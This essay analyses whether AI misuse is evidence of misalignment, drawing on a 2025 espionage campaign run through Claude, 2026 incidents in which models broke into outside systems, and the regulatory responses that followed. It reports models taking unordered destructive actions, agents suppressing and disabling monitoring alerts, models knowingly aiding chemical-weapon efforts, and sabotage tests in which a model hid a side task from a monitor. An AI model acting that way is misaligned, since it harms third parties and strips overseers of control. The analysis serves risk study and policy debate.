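Three months later OpenAI gave a figure for its reports to the police. It wrote on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is a little over two a day:

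200 ÷ 92 ≈ 2.2

OpenAI did not break the number down, so it could include many threats that had nothing to do with poisons or biology. OpenAI does refer some users to the police, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison, so it is unclear whether it changed its practice after the Journal's story. In the same post, the company announced that ChatGPT would give more cautious answers to people whose recent conversations contained warning signs of violence.

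### Where developers place their newest models

The Journal's investigation also covered OpenAI's assessment of the danger. The Decoder reports that the company lowered GPT-5's precautionary "High" rating for biology in the autumn of 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the model's release. Executives reportedly also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would obstruct health researchers. The lower rating may still have been correct, since better tests could have justified it. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so its rating is weak evidence of how dangerous the company's newest models are.

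Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 addressed misuse by people with only a basic technical education. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic considered a higher threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Tests had clearly placed Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, well below that threshold. For its current models, Anthropic wrote that "the evidence is no longer certain" and that it could not give the same assurance.

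As with Opus 4, Anthropic added protections because it could not rule the danger out, not because it had found that the models crossed the threshold. Safeguards on its newer models, most notably Claude Fable 5, restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions, including many that earlier classifiers would have let through.

None of the five biological cases involved Fable or the Mythos models, so they can't show how much those models would help an expert who got past the safeguards. The trial with 153 beginners can't show this either, because the people Anthropic now worries about already know how to work in a laboratory.

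## Whether warnings about misuse carry over to misalignment

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a database that attributed 211 of the 370 AI incidents it recorded in 2025, or 57%, to malicious actors. Finke suggests that if countries agreed to limit AI development, they could treat further incidents as a sign that it was too early to relax the limits. That would count chatbot scams together with AI systems escaping their developers' control, which makes sense only if misuse is evidence about misalignment. If it isn't, the public evidence about misalignment is much more limited and consists mainly of the intrusions of summer 2026 and developers' own tests.

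Misuse could matter politically even if it is poor evidence about misalignment. For example, a hacking campaign may lead to laws that help control AI systems even if it reveals almost nothing about what those systems would do unasked.

### Why misuse might be evidence

An AI model's skills work the same way whether a person directs the model or it acts on its own. In GTG-1002's campaign, Claude mapped networks, collected passwords and used them to get into further systems. A model that tried to escape its developer's control would need those skills too. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, lists eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions. In one, the model copies itself to computers outside the company and runs there on its own. In another, it keeps running inside the company without permission.

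Anthropic's argument that its models are safe depends partly on what they can't do. One of the report's four main claims is that Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model at the time, couldn't do ambitious harm under monitoring because it wasn't good enough at carrying out complex long-term plans or at reasoning without leaving a readable trace. If spies can get complex work out of a model, that kind of claim becomes weaker, but only somewhat, because GTG-1002's operators had built a program that kept Claude on track, and they stepped in at important moments.

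Anthropic also uses a model's behaviour under instruction as evidence of its abilities. To find out whether Opus 4.6 could hide sabotage, researchers told it to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Because the researchers ordered the deception, the result measures how well the model can deceive but not how likely it is to try.

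The espionage campaign also exposed poor judgement in Claude, which accepted the operators' false claim that the work was security testing, much as it later accepted Anthropic's mistaken statement that it was offline. Both times it failed to check a convenient story properly against what it found. Someone who had studied the 2025 campaign might have guessed that a model would also misjudge its situation when nobody was trying to fool it.

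That resemblance may be superficial. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 intrusion with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model noticed the signs more often but went ahead just as often. It had therefore not simply been mistaken about whether the internet was real. Anthropic could replay the spies' conversations too, adding signs that the targets had never agreed to a test. If Claude still carried on, the campaign would be much better evidence about misalignment.

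Misuse can also reveal how long a company takes to notice a problem. Anthropic needed about two weeks to spot the spies, but the gap in its safeguards against biological weapons lasted eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap affected the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access to them and generated around 133 million exchanges.

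Anthropic also failed to notice its own models' intrusions until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) cited this failure against the company's argument that a seriously misaligned model would reveal itself in the records its monitors check. If Anthropic had overlooked real break-ins in its own records, he asked, "are you sure you would notice?"

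Spies and misaligned models escape notice in different ways. Spies hide their location and split the work into harmless-looking pieces. A misaligned model may already be running inside the company, and a monitor may accept its written reasoning at face value, as happened with Mythos 5. If a company is slow to detect spies, that is a reason to suspect it would also be slow to detect a misaligned model, but it doesn't show how long detection would take.

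### Why it might not be

Suppose a burglar pretends to have lost a key and gets a locksmith to open a stranger's house. The neighbours learn that the locksmith can open that lock and doesn't ask for proof of ownership, but they learn almost nothing about whether the locksmith breaks into houses at night.

A model that had no aims of its own and did whatever users asked, even if they were deceitful, would have been just as useful to GTG-1002. It might have been more useful, since a model inclined to act on its own could have ignored its instructions or strayed from the target. If obedient models are easier to misuse and less likely to act unasked, a case of misuse is slight evidence against misalignment.

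Misuse and misalignment also differ in their remedies. Anthropic ended its own part in the espionage campaign by closing the group's accounts, but this remedy wasn't available when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because there was no customer to ban.

Anthropic has records of both misuse and misalignment incidents, so its ratings of misalignment risk give some idea of how it weighs the two. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Sixteen days later, Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. Its next rating, in February 2026, was practically the same.

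Anthropic raised its risk rating only after the models themselves had behaved badly. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, covered a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic rated the risk as still very low but higher than before, after observing a "willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks". In August it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic explained that it had become less certain, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz.

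This comparison slightly favours the case against transfer. Anthropic already knew about the spies when it published the October rating. It also excluded harm that people cause deliberately from its February assessment, so the rating stayed the same partly because of how Anthropic had defined the question.

### A worked example

The table uses invented numbers to make ability and inclination easier to tell apart. Each row starts with the probability an observer gives to a claim. The next two columns give the chance of seeing the event if the claim is true and if it is false.

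| Event | Claim | Before | Chance of event if true | Chance of event if false | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the espionage campaign | Models can run most of an intrusion | 30% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 87% |
| Report of the espionage campaign | Models will act seriously against their makers' wishes | 20% | 0.9 | 0.85 | 21% |
| An intrusion that nobody ordered | Models will act seriously against their makers' wishes | 20% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% |

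The last column follows from Bayes' rule, which divides the chance of seeing the event with the claim true by the total chance of seeing it:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 87%

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.85) ≈ 21%

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%

How strongly a report supports a claim depends mostly on how much more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A report of the espionage campaign is 16 times as likely if models can run most of an intrusion as if they can't. It is only about 1.06 times as likely if the claim about misalignment is true as if it is false, because spies will try to trick a model, and will often succeed, whether or not it would ever act on its own. A report of the intrusion that nobody ordered is 5 times as likely if the claim about misalignment is true as if it is false.

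People who disagree about the incidents can express their disagreement by changing these numbers. The 87% assumes a probability of only 0.05 that Anthropic would publish such a report if its model couldn't do the work. Someone who thinks the report was largely marketing might raise that probability to 0.3, which would lower the result to 53%.

The 21% depends on how close 0.85 is to 0.9. If a well-behaved model would usually have seen through the spies' disguise, 0.85 is too high. Lowering it to 0.45 would raise the result to 33%. If spies can use obedient models most easily, the two numbers might be swapped, which would give 19%.

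The 56% assumes a probability of 0.1 that a well-behaved model would break into a real company because of a badly built test. People who mainly blame the tests for the intrusions of 2026 might raise that probability to 0.4, which would lower the result to 24%, only slightly above the figure for the espionage campaign. The experiments in which Anthropic's models behaved very differently in the same exercise are a reason to keep the probability low.

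An observer's conclusion also depends on their initial estimate. After an intrusion that no one had ordered, an observer who started at 5% would be at 21%, and one who started at 50% would be at 83%. Both would have good reason to raise their estimates, but they would still disagree. After the espionage campaign, they would be at about 5% and 51%, almost where they started.

More cases of misuse would add little evidence about misalignment. If ten campaigns were fully independent evidence, they would together raise the probability from 20% to 31%. The actual increase would be smaller, because the campaigns are not independent. Spies who trick similar models exploit much the same weakness.

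Misuse can still affect the overall danger. To do serious harm against its makers' wishes, a model must be both able and inclined to do it. If the two are independent, the observer's estimate before the espionage campaign was:

30% × 20% = 6%

Afterwards it was:

87% × 20% ≈ 17%

The observer's estimate of the danger has almost tripled because the model turned out to be more capable, even though the observer has learned nothing about its inclinations. This is probably the best reason for people worried about misalignment to pay attention to misuse. But once everyone accepts that models can run intrusions, another hacking campaign adds very little to that estimate.

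### When a model knows what it is helping with

Anthropic's February 2026 report assesses the risk of sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all the company's models, rates sabotage separately from help with chemical and biological weapons.

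Both documents nevertheless include the same finding about chemical weapons. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. The models were more open to harmful misuse than Anthropic would have liked, and in some instances they were "knowingly supporting—in small ways—efforts toward chemical weapon development".

Such a case is misuse because a person directs the harm. But Anthropic trains its models to refuse this kind of help, and the model was not deceived about the purpose. In the alignment assessment reproduced in the report, Anthropic counts cooperation with harmful users as misaligned behaviour, alongside harmful actions the model takes independently.

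By August Anthropic had a definition of misalignment that fits this case better. As Mowshowitz quotes it, part of a model's processing is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person with full understanding would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. The constitution is the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Knowingly helping with a chemical weapon would count as misaligned, whoever asked for the help. An honest mistake would not, so if the spies really fooled Claude in 2025, its work for them might not count as misaligned.

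Knowingly helping with misuse should therefore move the observer's estimate more than the espionage campaign did. If such help is 60% likely from models that will act seriously against their makers' wishes and 35% likely from others, the estimate rises from 20% to 30%. These numbers are invented too, and there are good reasons not to put the two likelihoods further apart. The help was small and happened in tests, and Anthropic did not say how often. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was in a test, and that this mainly affected its willingness to cooperate with misuse, so it may act differently with a real criminal.

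Misuse would be a stronger warning about misalignment if the same trait caused both. In February, Anthropic thought most of the bad behaviour it had seen came from overeagerness and pursuing users' goals too aggressively. It wrote that the goal of completing assigned tasks explained this behaviour well, and that such failures seemed unlikely to lead to the catastrophes it was assessing. In August, according to Webull, the company again described models taking misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but this time it raised its risk rating.

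A model that puts the task ahead of everything else might help a user poison someone, and might also break into a company's systems to find an answer it needs. Researchers could test this by comparing many models to see whether those most willing to help malicious users also overstep most often on their own. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues already treat the two problems together, since their simulated cases of alignment failure include both agents that help users commit fraud and agents that covertly change code.

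METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed Anthropic's February report before the company revised it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found some of the supporting claims weak. METR agreed partly because people had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without any major incident.

An early version of Opus 4.6 took control of an outsider's machine during a test, and Anthropic did not find the incident until July. Since it was an early version, this probably happened before METR wrote its review. Finke makes the general point that a lack of incidents is only weak evidence of safety. That evidence is weaker still when companies have not searched their own records.

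News coverage in February mostly missed the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Anthropic had assessed what its models might do without a malicious person directing them. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* opened with chemical weapons and explained the report's actual subject further down. One headline is weak evidence, but it suggests that misuse is easier to turn into news than misalignment is.

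### What an incident needs to change policy

The LessWrong essay that argues for a halt to the most advanced AI work lists seven conditions for a warning shot that could lead to such a halt. It applies them to AI-aided pandemics and attacks on infrastructure, and they can also be applied to the espionage campaign.

| Condition | Espionage campaign | AI-aided pandemic | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
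| Likely | It happened | Plausible | Very likely |
| Early enough | Yes | Doubtful | Probably |
| Vivid | No | Yes | Yes, if people lose a service |
| Sudden | Partly | Yes | Not if attacks grow gradually |
| Unexpected | Partly | Yes | Only if unusually severe |
| People blame AI | Yes | Hard to establish | Likely |
| Turns people against AI development | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The model's role in the espionage campaign was clear because the company that ran the model announced what it had done. But the public never learned the victims' names, and nobody visibly lost electricity or money. Anthropic argued that defenders needed the same abilities, and Congress mostly discussed how to stay ahead of China.

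A pandemic would be vivid, but people might never find out that AI had played a part. Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, or where the 1918 influenza began. A virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. The proof could be in an AI company's records, but an attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models, or use an open-weight model that leaves no such records. AI would also help develop the vaccines, which could make people want more AI. The pandemic could overwhelm governments while slowing AI development much less.

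An attack on power or water is more promising as a warning, since a whole town notices when it loses either one. But people may get used to such attacks if they worsen gradually. An enemy state could also carry out the attack during a larger crisis, and people would then direct most of their anger at that state.

Meeting every condition at once is difficult. If each of the seven had a 70% chance and all were independent, the chance of meeting all of them would be:

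0.7⁷ ≈ 8%

The real figure could be higher, because the conditions tend to occur together; a vivid event, for example, is often sudden too. Still, the essay's advice against waiting for a warning is understandable.

Even a good warning might come too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* mentions a researcher who would change their mind if an AI took control of a data centre, and objects that this would probably be too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters. This was a smaller event, but uncomfortably close to the researcher's example, and no government stopped AI development because of it.

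A response to misuse that falls short of a halt could still reduce the danger from misalignment, even though it counts as a failure under the seven conditions, which suit people who want a halt. Protecting a model's weights makes it harder for a thief to steal them and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. A company that must report serious incidents needs staff to look for them, and those staff may also notice a model acting on its own. More secure networks are harder for both human attackers and misaligned models to break into. The essay acknowledges that effective governance might come in many steps, but expresses doubt that there will be enough time.

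Other responses would help with only one of the dangers. Checking customers' identities, for example, does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company that made it. Some responses could make misalignment more dangerous. If a government reacts to hacking by giving AI agents wide powers to defend its networks, a misaligned agent would already have the kind of access that GTG-1002 had to break in to get.

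### Doubts about governments

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that governments would respond well to any warning about AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he considers two objections. The first is that his argument misunderstands what governments would need to do about AI. The second is that their response depends on the seniority of the officials who advise them to act sensibly. He has some sympathy for the second but remains sceptical, and wants more decisive tests of both.

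Pandemic policy was the main test case in the discussion. If governments would not end risky research on viruses even after COVID-19, it was hard to see why a smaller shock would make them control AI. The comparison is a particular problem for the idea that warnings about misuse carry over to misalignment. Nobody has established that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so governments would have had to treat the pandemic as a warning about a related danger, risky research. They would have to make the same kind of inference to treat AI misuse as a warning about misalignment.

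The replies under *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* suggest that the test was less decisive than it looks. One person asked whether anyone was building public support for pandemic preparedness, and another knew of nobody working on it "really seriously". A group mentioned in the discussion had suspended its operations. Governments may have done little partly because hardly anybody was pressing them to adopt a specific proposal. The LessWrong essay similarly says that a crisis tends to favour whatever policy is ready and looks easy.

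Misuse might help most with preparing for misalignment, because it happens often enough to give agencies practice. When police forces, cybersecurity agencies and AI companies work on ordinary attacks, they learn whom to call, what records to keep and how to tell whether AI was involved. They would need all of this if a model escaped control. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines a warning shot as a public display of misalignment. It argues that almost nobody is planning for warning shots, especially ambiguous ones, and that doing so could be very valuable. Hacking by spies would not meet this definition, but the response to it could be part of the preparation.

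Some measures against misaligned AI don't require governments to believe in misalignment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) discusses scenarios in which people could not regain control of a hostile AI, many of which involve engineered pathogens. It suggests that monitoring the equipment for making such pathogens would deprive the AI of a weapon and also make terrorist attacks less likely. A government that cared only about terrorists would therefore have enough reason to do it. The paper adds that American lawmakers had promoted several measures on biological risks over the previous year, but that it was unclear whether any had enough support to pass. That uncertainty is some evidence for Soares's view.

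### Focusing events

Political scientists have studied for decades how disasters affect policy. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found both successes and failures. Such disasters can be focusing events, usually defined as rare, sudden events that cause harm or reveal harm to come. The harm falls mainly on one area or group, and the public and policy-makers learn of the event at the same time (Mowl 2005, *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*).

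By this definition, COVID-19 was not a good test, because it spread over months and hurt people everywhere. The espionage campaign also fits badly. Its victims were scattered over several countries and mostly unknown to one another, so they could not easily organise, and Anthropic told the authorities long before it told the public. An attack that left one American city without water for a week would fit nearly every part of the definition.

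*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* explains that a focusing event can reveal a policy failure, bring together people who want to correct it, and briefly make change possible. But Birkland (2018) later warned against assuming that such an event leads to policies that address the real problem. Such an event gives advocates better arguments for changes that they may have already wanted and that may have little to do with the cause of the disaster.

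*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 as an example of a shock that prompted action when forecasts had not. Americans had known about Soviet science without being alarmed. By 1959, the annual budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. The response was quick and effective, but its purpose was to win a technological race. At the December 2025 hearing, members of Congress drew a similar lesson from the espionage campaign.

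Misuse can prepare people for a focusing event even if it isn't one itself. A steady series of hacking cases gives officials, researchers and victims a reason to form lasting groups and write proposals. If a misaligned model then causes a sudden disaster, those groups will have proposals ready. But people propose what they know, so a group that has spent five years on stolen passwords and false identities may respond to a misaligned model by asking for better identity checks.

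### When a warning speeds up a race

Governments and companies also watch their rivals. The economic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which a disaster would hurt the leader of the race and the follower equally, can be reduced to a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose that leading is worth 100 and following is worth nothing. There is a 30% chance of a disaster that costs each of them 200. All these numbers are invented:

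leading: 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 40

following: 0 − 0.3 × 200 = −60

Leading is better by 100. Now suppose that a warning convinces everyone that the disaster would cost 1,000:

leading: 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −200

following: 0 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −300

Leading is still better by 100. Each developer expects to lose from the race but hurries because it expects to lose even more by coming second. The paper calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that the region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

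A warning can also increase the pressure. Suppose a developer believes that the chance of disaster is 20% if it leads and 40% if its rival does. When the disaster costs 200, leading is better by 140. When it costs 1,000, the gap is 300:

(100 − 0.2 × 1,000) − (0 − 0.4 × 1,000) = 300

The more a developer fears the disaster, the more it wants to be the one in charge. Misuse by a rival country's spies may be especially likely to strengthen that wish, because it gives people a reason to distrust the rival as well as the technology.

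The result depends on the assumption that waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. If one developer's pause made the other pause too, the disaster would become less likely and the harm from it would no longer cancel out. The paper cites a different model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers can agree to be careful when they expect the harm from misalignment to exceed the advantage of being first. That model describes the choice before a race begins, so early warnings may be more useful than late ones. Most early warnings have been about misuse.

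The cost also stops cancelling out if it falls on only one of the developers. Suppose the leader alone would have to pay 400 in compensation after a disaster. With the other numbers as they were after the warning:

leading: 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 400 = −320

following: 0 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −300

Following is now the better choice. The paper calculates that liability equal to twice the disaster's cost to one player would eliminate the suicide region. Making the winner share the prize could also eliminate it, because coming second would no longer be so bad.

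Misuse could help to make AI developers legally liable for the harm their models cause. A company hacked with the help of an AI model can calculate its losses and sue the developer, whereas nobody would be left to sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Judges would then have to decide what precautions a developer owes to strangers, and insurers would have to price the risk of carelessness. These rules could also apply to harm that a model causes without being asked to. The threat of paying for smaller disasters would give developers a reason to be careful before a larger one, since the same failure could lead to either. Liability would do much less to slow a race between countries, because a government that expected to win could protect its own developers from lawsuits.

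## Official responses from July to December 2026

Congress invited Anthropic to testify after the espionage campaign of 2025. After the break-ins of summer 2026, which nobody had ordered, authorities in the United States and Europe began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and California took OpenAI to court.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. On 30 September, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed AI security incidents. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation to CBS News and said it also covered other AI companies.

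On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Those details come from one person who spoke to Axios and who also said the agency would compel executives to testify. Later in October, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

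Consumer law does not fit these break-ins well, because the organisations the models attacked were not complaining about a product they had bought. The FTC would have a clearer case if a company had told customers that its testing was safe while knowing of serious lapses. That may be why the FTC asked for marketing materials.

A request about "security incidents" could cover both hacking by spies and models acting without instructions. The timing suggests that the models' break-ins mattered more, because news of the investigation came 12 days after Google became the fourth developer to confirm that one of its models had entered real companies' systems.

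### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a separate investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares. Both grounds apply to any business, so Bonta did not have to show that the break-in met the high thresholds in the state's new AI law.

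Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. OpenAI's own account partly supports this, since one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in May. But those signs are easier to interpret in hindsight, and a court will have to decide how a careful company would have interpreted them at the time.

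Bonta also argues that OpenAI deceived the public about safety. As evidence, the complaint cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The most striking claim in the complaint is about incidents that the public never heard of. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. That is at most about a third:

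27 ÷ 80 ≈ 34%

The number is a poor measure of severity, because an agent that opens a forbidden web page and a group of 700 agents that attacks a company might each count as one incident. OpenAI may have left out serious cases or only trivial ones. But if the number is right, companies have been choosing which cases of misalignment the public sees, as they do with misuse.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He listed steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. The admissions by Anthropic, Meta and Google support his point that other labs face the same challenge. But a company can still be careless when others share its failing, and OpenAI has admitted that it did not run its existing monitoring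 programs on the tests that led to the break-in.

The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be trivial for a company of this size:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could also count the people whom OpenAI misled. With an invented figure of one million, the penalty would be enormous:

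1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion

Bonta is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. The order could matter more than the money, since it might set out what precautions a developer must take before testing a model's hacking abilities.

The lawsuit may also affect how much companies disclose. Some of Bonta's evidence comes from reports that OpenAI published voluntarily, and a rival might conclude that publishing less is safer. But Bonta also objects to the gap between 80 and 27, so withholding information carries legal risk too. Developers will have more reason to be open if the court is harder on misleading statements than on honest accounts of failure.

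### Trump's task force and changing statements

On 14 September President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a federal AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC will lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

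Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reported that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. One of its two leaders also heads the agency investigating some of those companies. This could make the task force better informed, but it could also make the companies more guarded with it.

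It is hard to say what prompted the announcement. The break-ins that no one had ordered had been in the news all summer, and Google had made its admission 16 days earlier. But CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* notes that Trump had met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies the week before. They may have influenced him more than any single incident did.

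In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Members of Congress had made a similar point about China at the hearing on the espionage campaign. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He had stopped dismissing the danger, at least in these remarks.

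The FTC is enforcing an existing consumer law, which the government can do without new regulation of AI. Its investigation therefore conflicts less with Trump's position than it might seem to.

### A government test of four chatbots

In the spring of 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours.

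According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the GAO chose two test scenarios after talking to experts: a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each. The published results refer to the chatbots by letter, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answer.

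In every case the safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past them with techniques that were already common. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which makes its finding stronger than one based only on how convincing an answer sounds.

The information in the plans was not new. The office's concern was that AI could assemble it within hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. If a person would have needed two weeks of full-time work, or 80 hours, the uplift in speed would be:

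U = 80 ÷ 12 ≈ 7

The two-week figure is an assumption. Measuring the actual time would require a second team to plan the same attack without AI. RAND's 2024 experiment included teams without AI and found that AI gave no benefit. But RAND scored the quality of plans for a biological attack, while GAO was struck by the speed of planning much simpler attacks.

A feasible plan also brings a bomber closer to success than someone trying to make a virus, who would still have to do the kind of laboratory work that most of the 153 beginners failed at. GAO's test is weaker evidence of how many people would obtain such a plan, because its investigators were persistent and knew how to get around safeguards. A real attacker might give up after a refusal or lose the account.

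ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) quoted Senator Maggie Hassan's warning that criminals or terrorists could misuse AI in this way. The companies generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

### Europe's new powers

The European Union planned its response to AI-aided hacking before it could punish any developer. In July the European Commission presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI to protect European networks from the weaknesses that advanced models can find or create. The plan included a new European centre of expertise for evaluating models, which should be working in 2027. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that testing models before release was key to reducing the risk.

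On 2 August the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. It can now demand information and access to a model, run its own evaluations, and restrict or recall a model on the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company that sells $10 billion a year, the maximum would be:

3% × $10 billion = $300 million

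The office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 staff. Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández reported in Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 people worked on AI safety. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had more records from that one test than they could read.

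The Commission first used its powers in August, a few weeks after the break-ins became public. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission did not name the companies and left some out because it had already been in close contact with them.

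According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Commission's questions about security included whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Others were about outside testing and how companies monitor the use of their models. The questions therefore covered both misalignment and misuse.

By mid-October the AI Office had also sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews. The Commission wanted more detail about what had happened and whether the models had entered the systems of any organisation based in the EU.

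Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's report relied on anonymous sources, and the plan could still change.

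#### Whether the law covers testing

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not apply. It exempts research, and both companies' models broke into other systems during internal tests. Joana Soares's article *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describing the Act as "product legislation". Many of the Act's duties begin when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. A model that is not yet on sale may not be a product in that sense, even if it has broken into a real company's systems.

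The Commission interprets the Act differently. It told Joana Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. A company that failed to foresee a break-in during a test could therefore have broken the rules on risk assessment, even if it had not released the model. People familiar with the planned investigations made the same argument to Bloomberg.

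The Commission has already applied this view to an earlier case. In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required. The Act would not have required a report if the exemption covered everything that happens in a test.

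The Commission's interpretation fits the law's purpose better. Safeguards are often off during testing, so an exemption for all testing would apply when a model may be at its most dangerous. But judges also consider a law's wording, and Gori said that experts had not reached a clear consensus about models still in testing.

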